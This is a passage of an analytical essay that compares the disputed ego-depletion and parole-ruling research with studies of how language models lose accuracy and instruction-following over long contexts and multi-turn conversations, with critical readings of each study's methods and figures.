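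The 36-laboratory test also shows that a result can depend on which participants are analysed. Following rules they had preregistered before analysing the data, Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants, many of them for making too many errors in crossing out letters. With everybody included, d rises to 0.08 and becomes statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made the researchers bury this positive result in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the paper's abstract reports the result.

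They also scored the figure-tracing task in two ways. Depleted people gave up about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes, which was a significant difference (d = 0.15), but they did not use significantly fewer sheets of paper (d = 0.05). Combining the two measures gave an effect of 0.12, with an interval that just included zero. A single laboratory that hadn't preregistered its analysis could have reported only the time difference. Flexible analysis of this kind can mislead without any dishonesty. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant has a 23% chance of a positive result when there is no real effect.

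### Were the tasks too weak?

Defenders of the theory say that the large tests never depleted anyone. In the original version of the letter task, people first get used to crossing out every "e" and then have to override the habit. The 2016 test left out the first stage, so Baumeister and Vohs argued that participants had no habit to override. Junhua Dang, who later led the 12-laboratory test, supported them with a reanalysis showing that the depletion group was hardly more tired than the comparison group (d = 0.07; Dang, 2016). In the depletion group, people who reported more effort on the first task were slower and less consistent on the second. In the comparison group, reported effort made no significant difference.

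Baumeister takes this to mean that the 2016 replication had "sort of worked", but differences in ability could explain it more simply. The experimenters randomly assigned people to groups, but not to levels of reported effort. Someone who is bad at this kind of task will find the hard version a struggle and then do badly on the next task too, without using anything up. The easy version wouldn't reveal this, because almost anybody can do it. Dang also tried four ratings, and only the effort rating showed the pattern.

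The low fatigue scores are a better argument. Hagger and Chatzisarantis accept that the length of the first task matters, but they point out that theirs was about as long as the tasks in many earlier experiments that reported depletion. If a few minutes of mild effort is too little to deplete anyone, the earlier experiments with similarly short tasks should not have found large effects either, and their positive results become harder to believe.

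Baumeister claims that researchers rarely create the depleted state without finding its consequences. The test by Vohs and colleagues looks like an exception. People who wrote without using the letters A and N found their first task far harder than the comparison group (d = 3.09 for effort and difficulty), yet their later estimates were no worse (d = 0.01). In the letter-crossing version, the difference in effort was much smaller (0.46), but the estimated effect on the second task was larger (0.12). If the effect depended on exertion, it should have been larger in the writing version.

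A defender could reply that a task can feel difficult without being tiring. Across both versions, average fatigue rose only from 2.89 to 3.29 on a seven-point scale, and in an exploratory analysis the effect was larger among people who felt more tired. The second tasks are also open to question, since guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon may not take much self-control. The experimenters stopped the figure-tracing after 20 minutes, and people lasted 17 minutes on average, so many probably reached the limit, which could hide part of any difference. These objections are reasonable, but the researchers picked the tasks because they were common in the depletion literature, and the radish experiment also measured how long people kept trying to solve impossible puzzles.

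Baumeister's role in choosing the 2016 task is also disputed. Discover quotes Hagger and Chatzisarantis as saying they relied on his recommendation. He says they rejected every procedure he suggested, and that he then passed along one a colleague had found, which he knew nothing about.

### Half an hour of effort

A later test gave the defenders much better evidence. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues made the first task last 30 to 40 minutes, compared with less than ten in most earlier experiments. Participants had to resist looking at flashes throughout, then did a task that required them to respond to some signals but not others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, in laboratories and online, the effect size (d) was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation among the samples.

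Baumeister thinks this should settle the case. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in both of the larger null tests, accepts the result but argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that if a decline takes more than half an hour of hard mental work to produce, it is mental fatigue, which others had studied for a century. He says the original theory was about a special supply that a few minutes of self-control could drain, and some of its supporters had insisted that this was different from ordinary tiredness. He adds that the new result doesn't validate the older experiments with brief tasks, which would all have to be done again.

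Inzlicht seems right about this. The 2025 test is good evidence that long, demanding effort makes people worse at what they do next, but it doesn't show that a short task, such as five minutes of resisting food, has the same effect, or that effort uses anything up. Baumeister himself found that depleted people could perform well again when offered a good incentive, and he revised the theory to say that they conserve their remaining energy. Conserving energy is hard to distinguish from being less willing to try, as with Mackworth's observers, who improved after a telephone call. Inzlicht (2019), in *Strong effort manipulations reduce response caution*, reports that people become less cautious after strong effort, which hints that effort changes how people respond rather than what they are able to do.

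Detections reliably fall during a watch, and vigilance researchers dispute why. In the best tests of ego depletion, however, the decline after a brief first task is close to zero, so there may be almost nothing to explain. In 2013, Carter and McCullough urged psychologists to find out whether the effect existed before looking for a better theory of it. The two fields' findings differ less when the first task lasts half an hour, which is about how long the vigilance decrement usually takes to develop.

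### Parole rulings before a meal

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory came from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose days were divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so that they chose the easier option of leaving a prisoner in jail.

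This explanation holds only if the cases late in a session were about as strong as the early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each group prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole whatever the time of day. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

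The timing of the breaks could also produce a decline. Favourable rulings took longer than rejections, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch tends to fill the last few minutes with rejections. Andreas Glöckner simulated judges who behaved this way and never got tired, and their approval rate still dropped towards the end of a session. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of tiredness.

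Another psychologist, Daniël Lakens, thought the effect was too big. He put it at a d of about 2, more than three times even the 2010 estimate for depletion. If hunger or tiredness affected judgement that much, he argued, society would fall into disorder every day just before lunch. The implausible size is a good reason to suspect that something other than the judges' state was changing, though it doesn't show what went wrong. Some tiredness could still have contributed to the decline.

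Logs of long chats have the same weakness, since their late turns come mostly from people with hard problems.

### Which faults could recur with models

Several of the faults in this literature could easily recur in research on long interactions. Agent runs are expensive, so a study may include only a few. If a study has 20 short runs and 20 long ones, and 80% of the short runs succeed, a decline is statistically significant only if the long runs succeed about half the time or less. As with the small depletion experiments, any smaller decline would either go unreported or appear much larger than it is.

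In a long run, researchers can also score task success, broken instructions, tone or refusals, and can compare the first turn with the tenth or the hundredth. Choosing among these measures and comparisons after seeing the results creates the same problem as choosing between time and sheets of paper. A team that finds its model just as good at turn 50 as at turn 1 may not think the result is worth publishing.

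Researchers who test models could also forget to check that their manipulation worked. If the software has cleared or summarised the early history, a model at turn 100 may be processing a fairly short text, and a flat performance curve would be little evidence about long contexts. Checking this is much easier than asking people how tired they feel, because researchers who control the software can record exactly what text the model received.

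Studies of language models can avoid other weaknesses of the depletion experiments. Baumeister notes that psychologists keep their first tasks short partly because they pay participants by the half-hour. Researchers can give a model five turns or five hundred and see whether a longer history has a larger effect. Most depletion experiments compare different people, so nobody knows how a depleted person would have done without the first task. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, reduced this problem by testing people before and after an hour of demanding work, but the first test could have affected the second. Replaying a model's conversation with and without the earlier history avoids both problems, because the same model answers in both conditions and neither run affects the other. Another laboratory can repeat the test exactly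 if the company still offers that version of the model. But replaying one conversation, even a thousand times, shows only how the model handles that conversation, so a general claim about long interactions requires many different ones.

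## Text, distance and instructions that grow with every turn

A replay can show that a conversation's history makes a model do worse, but not which feature of the history causes the decline, because several features grow together. In the earlier example of 100-token messages and 300-token replies, suppose the user also adds a standing instruction every ten turns, such as "use metric units" or "keep it under 200 words".

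| Turn | Tokens the model reads | Tokens since the first message | Instructions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 4,100 | 4,000 | 2 |
| 21 | 8,100 | 8,000 | 3 |
| 41 | 16,100 | 16,000 | 5 |

The requests often get harder too. A user might start by asking for a function that sorts a list, and in message 41 ask for a change to it that doesn't break the six other functions that now depend on it.

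If the model's score falls from 90% to 70% over these turns, every column predicts the fall equally well, and no statistical method can separate their effects because the quantities all change together. Real chats are less regular, but a turn that contains a long document probably also differs in difficulty. To find out which quantities matter, researchers have to change one while holding the others constant.

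### More text around the same question

Even tests built to measure length can get this wrong. In one called Graphwalks, a longer input means a larger network for the model to search, so the task gets harder as the text grows. The experiments in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) avoided this by keeping the question fixed and varying only the irrelevant text around the answer. (Chroma sells search databases for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the limits of long inputs, but it published its code.)

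Chroma tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A typical question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" One sentence somewhere in a large collection of essays contained the answer. Some answer sentences closely matched the wording of the question, and others were only loosely related. With little surrounding text, the better models found both kinds. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster for the loosely related sentences.

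Misleading sentences, such as one about advice from a college professor, also hurt performance more in longer texts. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they couldn't find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. These two kinds of failure look the same in a score that counts only correct answers.

Chroma kept the question fixed as the text grew, but a text ten times as long has more sentences that look a bit like the answer. The decline might therefore come from a harder search and not from length itself.

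Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the need to search the text for relevant facts. They put the necessary facts at the start, the question at the end, and filler in between. They also asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as in the short version. But its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower.

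They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the filler. Masking blocks the model's attention to the filler, so it can't draw on those tokens when it produces the next one. It works from exactly the same words as in the short version, but the facts and the question are further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 86% to 67% on school maths problems. In another version, the blank spaces came before both the facts and the question, which stayed side by side. Scores still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, the other small model. Distance and total length therefore both seem to do some harm.

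The phrase "perfect retrieval" is too strong. The model recited the facts in a separate run, which shows that it could find them when asked, but not that it used them properly while solving the problem. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the facts first and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt, its maths score at about 26,000 tokens rose from 36% to 67%. Either a problem with length or a failure to look facts up unprompted would explain that gain. Tens of thousands of blank spaces are also rare in training data, and their unfamiliarity may cause some of the decline.

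Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o fell from 88% to 81% on the maths problems and still added the numbers correctly every time, while Gemini 2.0's maths score rose by six points. The Claude results are hard to use because the published table gives identical figures for two tasks, probably through a copying error.

An ordinary conversation is a more realistic filler. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) put real chats between people and older chatbots in front of unrelated graduate-level science questions, and gave the instructions for answering in the last message. All six models did somewhat worse. GPT-4o's score fell from 52% with no history to 45% after 4,000 tokens of chat, then barely changed, reaching 46% after 64,000. Other models also lost little after the first 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. This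 suggests that any unrelated history does some harm, and that another 50,000 tokens of it adds very little.

### The same text with the instruction moved

In a second experiment, Hankache and colleagues held the amount of text nearly constant and changed where the instruction was. This time the history consisted of multiple-choice questions and answers, in one version from subjects such as history and law. The instruction on how to answer appeared either only at the very top, or at the top and again just before the final science question. With 64,000 tokens of text, the models scored as follows:

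| | No history | Instruction only at the top | Instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 48% | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 21% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku | 37% | 32% | 35% |

Repeating a short instruction hardly changes the length, so length can't explain most of the fall in the middle column. Gemini Flash's 13% is also strange, because guessing among four options would score about 25%. Hankache and colleagues looked at the replies and found that the main problem was formatting. The models often gave answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, sometimes after choosing the right option.

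The models' accuracy fell 70% mostly because they stopped following an instruction about how to write down the answer, not because they became worse at science. That is a real failure, especially if other software has to read the reply, but a researcher who saw only the accuracy curve would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reasoning. Repeating an instruction also gives it more emphasis, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of distance alone.

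Distance is also different from position within the text. The best-known result on position is from *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Kutomanov (2026) reviews in *Instruction Capacity*. Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents and asked questions that only one part could answer. Accuracy was highest when that part was at the very beginning or end and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, even for models built to handle long texts.

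Relative position and distance would affect instruction-following differently over a conversation. An instruction from turn 5 is at the end of the text at turn 5, in the middle at turn 10, and in the first tenth at turn 50. If only relative position mattered, a model would follow the instruction worse around turn 10 and better again by turn 50, whereas if distance mattered, the model would keep getting worse at following it.

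Later work suggests that the weakness in the middle of a text is less fixed than it first appeared. Chroma placed its answer sentences at 11 different positions and found no notable difference. The literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes a positional bias that varies with the model, the task and the length of the text, and becomes marginal in some practical search settings.

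The text surrounding the target seems to matter a great deal. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the filler was encyclopedia and news text, the model did just as well in the middle as at the end.

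The wrong answers help explain this. In the first five models Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. The researchers accept that interference from similar questions may describe some of their results better than position does. But one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also lost 30 points when the problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose, so position can matter even without competing questions.

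*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that the weak middle is built into deep transformers, the design behind today's language models, and is present before training. However, the paper tracks this bias only through the first 100 training steps and leaves open whether special training could remove it, so the bias may not survive in the finished model.

### Instructions that pile up

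Users rarely give all their instructions at once. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test called MMMT-IF, in which models answered questions about images over 20 turns while up to six rules about the form of the answers accumulated. On average, the share of rules that three models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating every rule at the end of the input raised the share by an average of 22 points. The number of rules was the same either way, so much of the difficulty must have come from collecting them from across the conversation.

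*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, ten of them open, in longer conversations. Simulated users with different jobs and interests asked each model 50 questions in a row. The instructions, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky", came from real chats. Every version of the test used the same questions, and only the instructions and their timing differed. A turn counted as a success if the reply obeyed every instruction then in force.

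With a single instruction at the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50. An increasing number of instructions can't explain this drop, because there was only one. Models' poorer use of information in the middle of a long text can't easily explain it either, because the instruction stayed near the beginning.

The most informative version replaced the instruction every ten turns. When a new instruction arrived, at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1. The text was far longer at turn 41 than at turn 11, but the model followed a new instruction just as well. So neither the number of turns nor the amount of text had made it generally worse at following instructions. Unlike those totals, the distance from the instruction and the number of replies the model had written since then grew over each ten turns and went back to zero with the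 next instruction.

Accuracy did fall faster after each replacement than after the first instruction. The longer text may have caused this, or the earlier replies may have kept biasing the model towards the old instruction. This experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Accuracy fell most, by 63% on average, when instructions were added one at a time. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because replies had to follow one instruction at turn 1 but three by turn 50. In another version, which gave all three instructions at the start, accuracy fell by only 38%. Even after the third instruction had arrived, models that received them one by one did worse than models that had all three from the beginning. If only distance mattered, they should have done better, because some of their instructions were more recent. Scattered instructions may be harder to combine, which would fit the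 gain from repeating the rules in MMMT-IF.

Two details of the method could affect these numbers. Another language model judged the replies, and in a check it wrongly failed 11.5% of replies written to obey an instruction. If such errors were independent, a perfect assistant with three instructions would score only about 69%. That would exaggerate the difference between one instruction and three, but it wouldn't by itself make accuracy fall over 50 turns with the same instruction. Canaverde and colleagues also dropped the oldest text whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context (a sliding window), so the first instruction may no longer have been in the input. This was probably rare, because most of these models can read about 128,000 tokens, and 50 turns would exceed that only at more than 2,500 tokens per turn.

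Researchers can separate the effect of the number of instructions from the effect of conversation length by giving all the instructions in one message. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report in their first reply that included up to 500 specified keywords. When given 500 keywords, the best model included 68%. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored the reports from this experiment for 24 model configurations and found that compliance with 500 instructions ranged from 7% to 69%.

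As a user adds instructions, the share of replies that follow all of them can fall even if the model gets no worse at following each one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives GPT-4o's success rates for single instructions, from 98% for including keywords to 62% for hitting a specific character count. Suppose a user asks for certain keywords, bullet points, a placeholder, a set number of paragraphs and a set number of sentences. GPT-4o follows these 88% of the time on average when each is given alone. If the instructions didn't interfere with each other, it would follow all five in only 52% of replies. A user who added one per turn, starting with keywords, would see the share of fully correct replies fall from 98% to 52% over five turns.

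Kutomanov tried to express the limit as a single number by making every instruction equally simple. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text had the maximum density of words to replace. So even when the rules are equally simple, the number the model can follow depends on how often it has to use them.

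Many agents start with long instructions that contain many requirements. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a collection of instructions for agents, the average instruction is 1,723 words long and contains about 12 requirements. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. So an agent that breaks a rule at step 80 may have been quite likely to break it at step 1.

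Repeated changes to the same information can also make models less accurate, even without any extra text. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates, such as new values for a list of labels, and had to report the latest value of each. With text length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. A conversation in which the user keeps revising a budget or a travel plan has the same structure, and its length might be a poor measure of how hard it is to follow.

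### A long conversation with nothing forgotten

A small experiment found no forgetting. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts or rules at the start, such as the codename of a project. In every later message, they included 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it contradicting the original 12, and asked for a summary or an answer that depended on those 12. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when its test ended after about 140 turns, and the DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200.

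This is good evidence that a long, messy conversation doesn't necessarily make a model lose track. But Ma and Liu's task was easier than it seems, because the models kept restating the facts in their summaries. At turn 140, a model could copy a fact from a reply it had given a turn or two earlier instead of finding it in turn 1.

GPT-4o may even have had to do this. The 140 messages average 600 words each, which comes to about 112,000 tokens without the replies, and GPT-4o can read only 128,000 at once. Ma and Liu designed the conversation to fit, but if the software dropped the opening message near the end, the model could still have passed.

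The result therefore agrees with the experiments in which researchers repeated the instructions. Models seem to retain information very well when it comes up again every turn. The same models also failed in a way unrelated to long conversations. When asked for a 1,000-word essay in a single message, GPT-4o wrote 326 words.

### Two declines labelled as fatigue

In *SAGE*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play customer service agents who had to follow a company's written procedures, while another model played the customer. In most scenarios, scores rose between turn 1 and turn 5 and then fell by turn 15. For a property company, for example, the average overall score dropped from about 63 to 57 after turn 10. Shi and colleagues attributed the early rise to the information the agent gathers, such as an order number, and the later fall, which they called "context fatigue", to the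 difficulty of handling long contexts.

They describe no control for length in this analysis, and the conversations don't look very long. The models' average replies ranged from 14 to 93 characters, so 15 of them would total at most about 1,400 characters. The customer's messages and the written procedure add to this, but the procedure was already there at turn 1. Models that can find a sentence in tens of thousands of tokens should not run into a length limit here.

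The task probably changed instead. At turn 1 the agent may only have to ask what is wrong, while at turn 15 it may have to decide whether an angry customer qualifies for an exception. Conversations that reach turn 15 are also likely to be the difficult ones, as in logs of real chats. Shi and colleagues could test for an effect of length by replacing the conversation before each turn-15 decision with a short, accurate account of the case. If the model did no better, "context fatigue" would be the wrong name for the decline, since shortening the context hadn't helped.

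A more ambitious proposal treats fatigue as something that researchers can measure inside a model. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, defined a Fatigue Index for open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They calculate it each time the model produces a token:

FI = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.25 × D + 0.35 × E

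A is the share of the model's attention that goes to the original prompt, averaged over the attention heads in its last layer. D is a scaled measure of how far the model's internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. E is a penalty that applies when the model is unusually certain or uncertain about the next token. All three lie between 0 and 1. A higher index is supposed to mean more fatigue.

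The attention a model gives to all the tokens in its context adds up to 100%, so any attention given to a new token leaves less for the rest. If a model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be its length divided by the length of the context. A 200-token prompt would get 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 0.2% in a 100,000-token context.

If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the first term of the index would be 0 when the context contained only the prompt, 0.32 at 1,000 tokens and 0.399 at 100,000. Nearly all of the possible rise would come while the context was still short, and none of it would reflect a change in how the model treats its instructions. The same arithmetic affects the test in which Marwah and colleagues added neutral filler, because lengthening the context from 192 tokens to 1,446 would cut a fixed prompt's share of that even attention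 by a factor of 7.5.

Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so this doesn't prove that the measured decline is purely mechanical. It does mean that the raw share is the wrong thing to track. A better measure would divide the actual share by the even one:

relative attention = A ÷ (prompt tokens ÷ context tokens)

If the prompt received 60% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 0.6% at 100,000, its relative attention would be 3 both times, meaning it would still receive three times the average attention per token. A share of 0.6% might be too small to guide the reply, so dilution could be a real cause of failure. Researchers would have to test whether the model follows its instructions less well, because counting the lower share itself as a symptom assumes that dilution does harm.

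The index's own results give another reason for doubt. Marwah and colleagues tested how well each part picked out texts that had become severely repetitive, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Low attention to the prompt scored 0.31, worse than chance, so the repetitive texts tended to have more attention on the prompt. They still gave attention the largest weight, arguing that it reflects instruction following more directly than repetition. The whole index scored 0.98, but the measure of certainty alone scored 0.95. That is less impressive than it seems, because a model that repeats itself is almost by definition very certain about what comes next, as Marwah and colleagues partly acknowledge.

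Most of the experiments used one model, OPT-2.7B, and no output was longer than 120 tokens. The index also rose sharply within the first five tokens, so early that output length is an unlikely cause. Marwah and colleagues present "fatigue" as an analogy and limit their main claim to detecting repetitive text. The index may be useful for that in small models, but we can learn almost nothing from it about an assistant at turn 50.

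### How much newer models have improved

Some of these effects are smaller in newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested four newer releases from the companies behind the earlier models. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 did about as well in the middle as at the end of a 64,000-token text with solved maths problems as filler. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32 points in the middle, compared with 88 for the older MiMo-v2-Flash.

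But when the filler was unanswered questions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points with the target problem in the middle, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had its largest loss at only 8,000 tokens. A person handed a page of unanswered questions might also be unsure which one to answer. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought every model to within four points of its normal score at that length. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

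Models can also handle more instructions at once. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a 2026 rerun of the 500-keyword test. Older models began to ignore some instructions after about 100, and by 500 they dropped as many as half. Newer models handled many more before missing any, and GPT-5.5 did best. Including a keyword is about the simplest instruction there is, so this doesn't show that models have improved as much with instructions that conflict or need judgement.

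The improvement is less clear for instructions that must last through a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the 50-turn test by Canaverde and colleagues, lost up to 12% with a single instruction, but 25% with three given at the start and 40% when the three were added one at a time. It is a lightweight model, and a larger one might do better.

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and companies' own announcements may not provide the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the same four releases and found results for coding and agent tasks, but no scores from any of seven well-known families of long-context tests. A model can do very well on those coding and agent tasks and still miss an instruction in the middle of a long text, because the tests don't control where the instruction is.

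## Tasks given in pieces: a drop at the second turn

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, released in May 2025 by Philippe Laban of Microsoft Research and three colleagues, reports an average performance drop of 39% when requests arrive one piece at a time instead of complete. People often quote this figure as proof that long conversations make models perform worse, but the conversations in the study were short. Most fitted into 8,000 tokens and all of them into 20,000, because the researchers wanted to study ordinary chats rather than the limits of long contexts.

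### One request in five messages

Laban and colleagues took tasks with known answers and split each instruction into pieces, a process they call sharding. One task is a school maths problem about Jay, who needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the sharded version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. The other four say that he is fighting his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and that some melt. A model that answers before it receives the message about melting will probably answer three hours.

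A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. GPT-4o-mini then played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing the one that best fit the conversation. The researchers did not tell the tested model that more information was coming. The software scored each answer the model gave, and the conversation ended at the first correct answer or when the pieces ran out.

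The experiment had five conditions. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools and solving maths problems.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
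| Sharded | One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | As sharded, then a last message repeating every piece | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | Each message adds a piece and repeats the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

(The snowball condition has nothing to do with Jay.)

The main experiment tested 15 models under the first three conditions and added two tasks, describing tables and summarising documents. With ten runs of each instruction, it produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. The 39% is a relative loss, averaged over tasks and models. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 at writing Python, a loss of 25%, and from 26.5 to 13.3 at summarising, a loss of 50% even though the drop in points was smaller.

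In the concatenated condition, models received the reworded pieces all at once, which tests whether the rewording caused the drop. They kept 95.1% of their full performance on average, so most of the drop must come from spreading the pieces over several messages. The researchers had already excluded tasks on which rewording alone lowered the score by more than a fifth. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means 95.1% is not a general estimate of how well models perform on reworded tasks.

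### Less able or less reliable

Laban and colleagues summarised the ten scores for each task, S₁ to S₁₀, in three ways:

average performance = (S₁ + … + S₁₀) / 10

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the sharded condition, the best and worst runs of the same task were about 50 points apart. The researchers concluded that models become much less reliable in a conversation but lose little of their ability.

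Their formulas make this conclusion look firmer than it is. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which gives results like these:

| Passes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that went from eight passes to two would show no change in aptitude or unreliability, while one that went from ten to eight would show a huge rise in unreliability and no loss of aptitude. Almost any moderate decline will therefore look like a reliability problem, much as d′ can appear to fall in a watch with almost no false alarms. The results do show that models can still solve most of the split tasks some of the time.

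Reducing randomness didn't solve the problem. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When the researchers lowered it from 1 to 0, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. With sharded instructions, it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Models aren't perfectly deterministic at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

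### Two pieces are enough

If each turn lowered performance a little, splitting an instruction into more pieces should lower it steadily. Laban and colleagues tested this with 31 instructions that each had eight pieces. They merged the pieces to make versions with one to seven, which changed the number of pieces but not the task. The table gives the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores.

| Number of pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
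|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90th | 100 | 87 | 91 | 91 | 94 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, 10th | 81 | 38 | 45 | 26 | 29 | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 90th | 90 | 68 | 77 | 74 | 65 | 68 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10th | 58 | 23 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell by 43 points when the task was split into two pieces, and by another 19 as the number of pieces rose from two to eight. GPT-4o-mini's fell by 35 points and then by 10. The researchers concluded that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two. That describes GPT-4o-mini well, but GPT-4o kept getting somewhat worse.

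The 10th percentile is very sensitive to a few failures, so it exaggerates the size of the step. If the tasks were all pass-or-fail and equally hard, GPT-4o's figures would correspond to success rates of about 93% with one piece, 81% with two and 73% with eight. This conversion is rough because the tasks weren't equally hard, but it still gives a loss of about 12 percentage points for the second piece and little more than one point for each piece after that.

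These instructions were also unusually complicated, with eight pieces each, while most in the main experiment had three to five. Half of such an instruction leaves out a lot, and Laban and colleagues think a mix of simpler and harder instructions would probably give a more gradual curve.

Splitting an instruction into two messages lowers performance so much because the model has to reply to the first one without knowing everything it needs. A third or fourth message only prolongs the same problem.

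A smaller experiment in the original paper supports this explanation. Models translated ten German sentences into English, either all at once or two at a time over five turns, and could translate each pair without guessing what came next. On a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole text and 40.9 with the text in pieces, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Spreading the task over five turns did not lower either model's score, though the measure may miss inconsistencies between sentences.

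### Answering before the facts are in

The models usually tried to answer before they had all the information. On four of the six tasks, they mostly did so at the first turn. Timing varied more in maths and programming, where Laban and colleagues compared early and late answers. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. For GPT-4o, the figures were 36.0 and 90.4.

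This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control when models answered, and a model may wait more on some kinds of problem than on others. Waiting may also not remove the whole drop, since even the late answers scored below the models' average of about 80 on the same two tasks with full instructions.

An early guess can also affect later answers. In the sharded condition, answers tended to get longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction. The researchers suggest that models keep parts of solutions they built on wrong assumptions. In the example of Jay's snowballs, a model would adjust its three-hour answer when the user mentions the melting instead of recalculating from the start.

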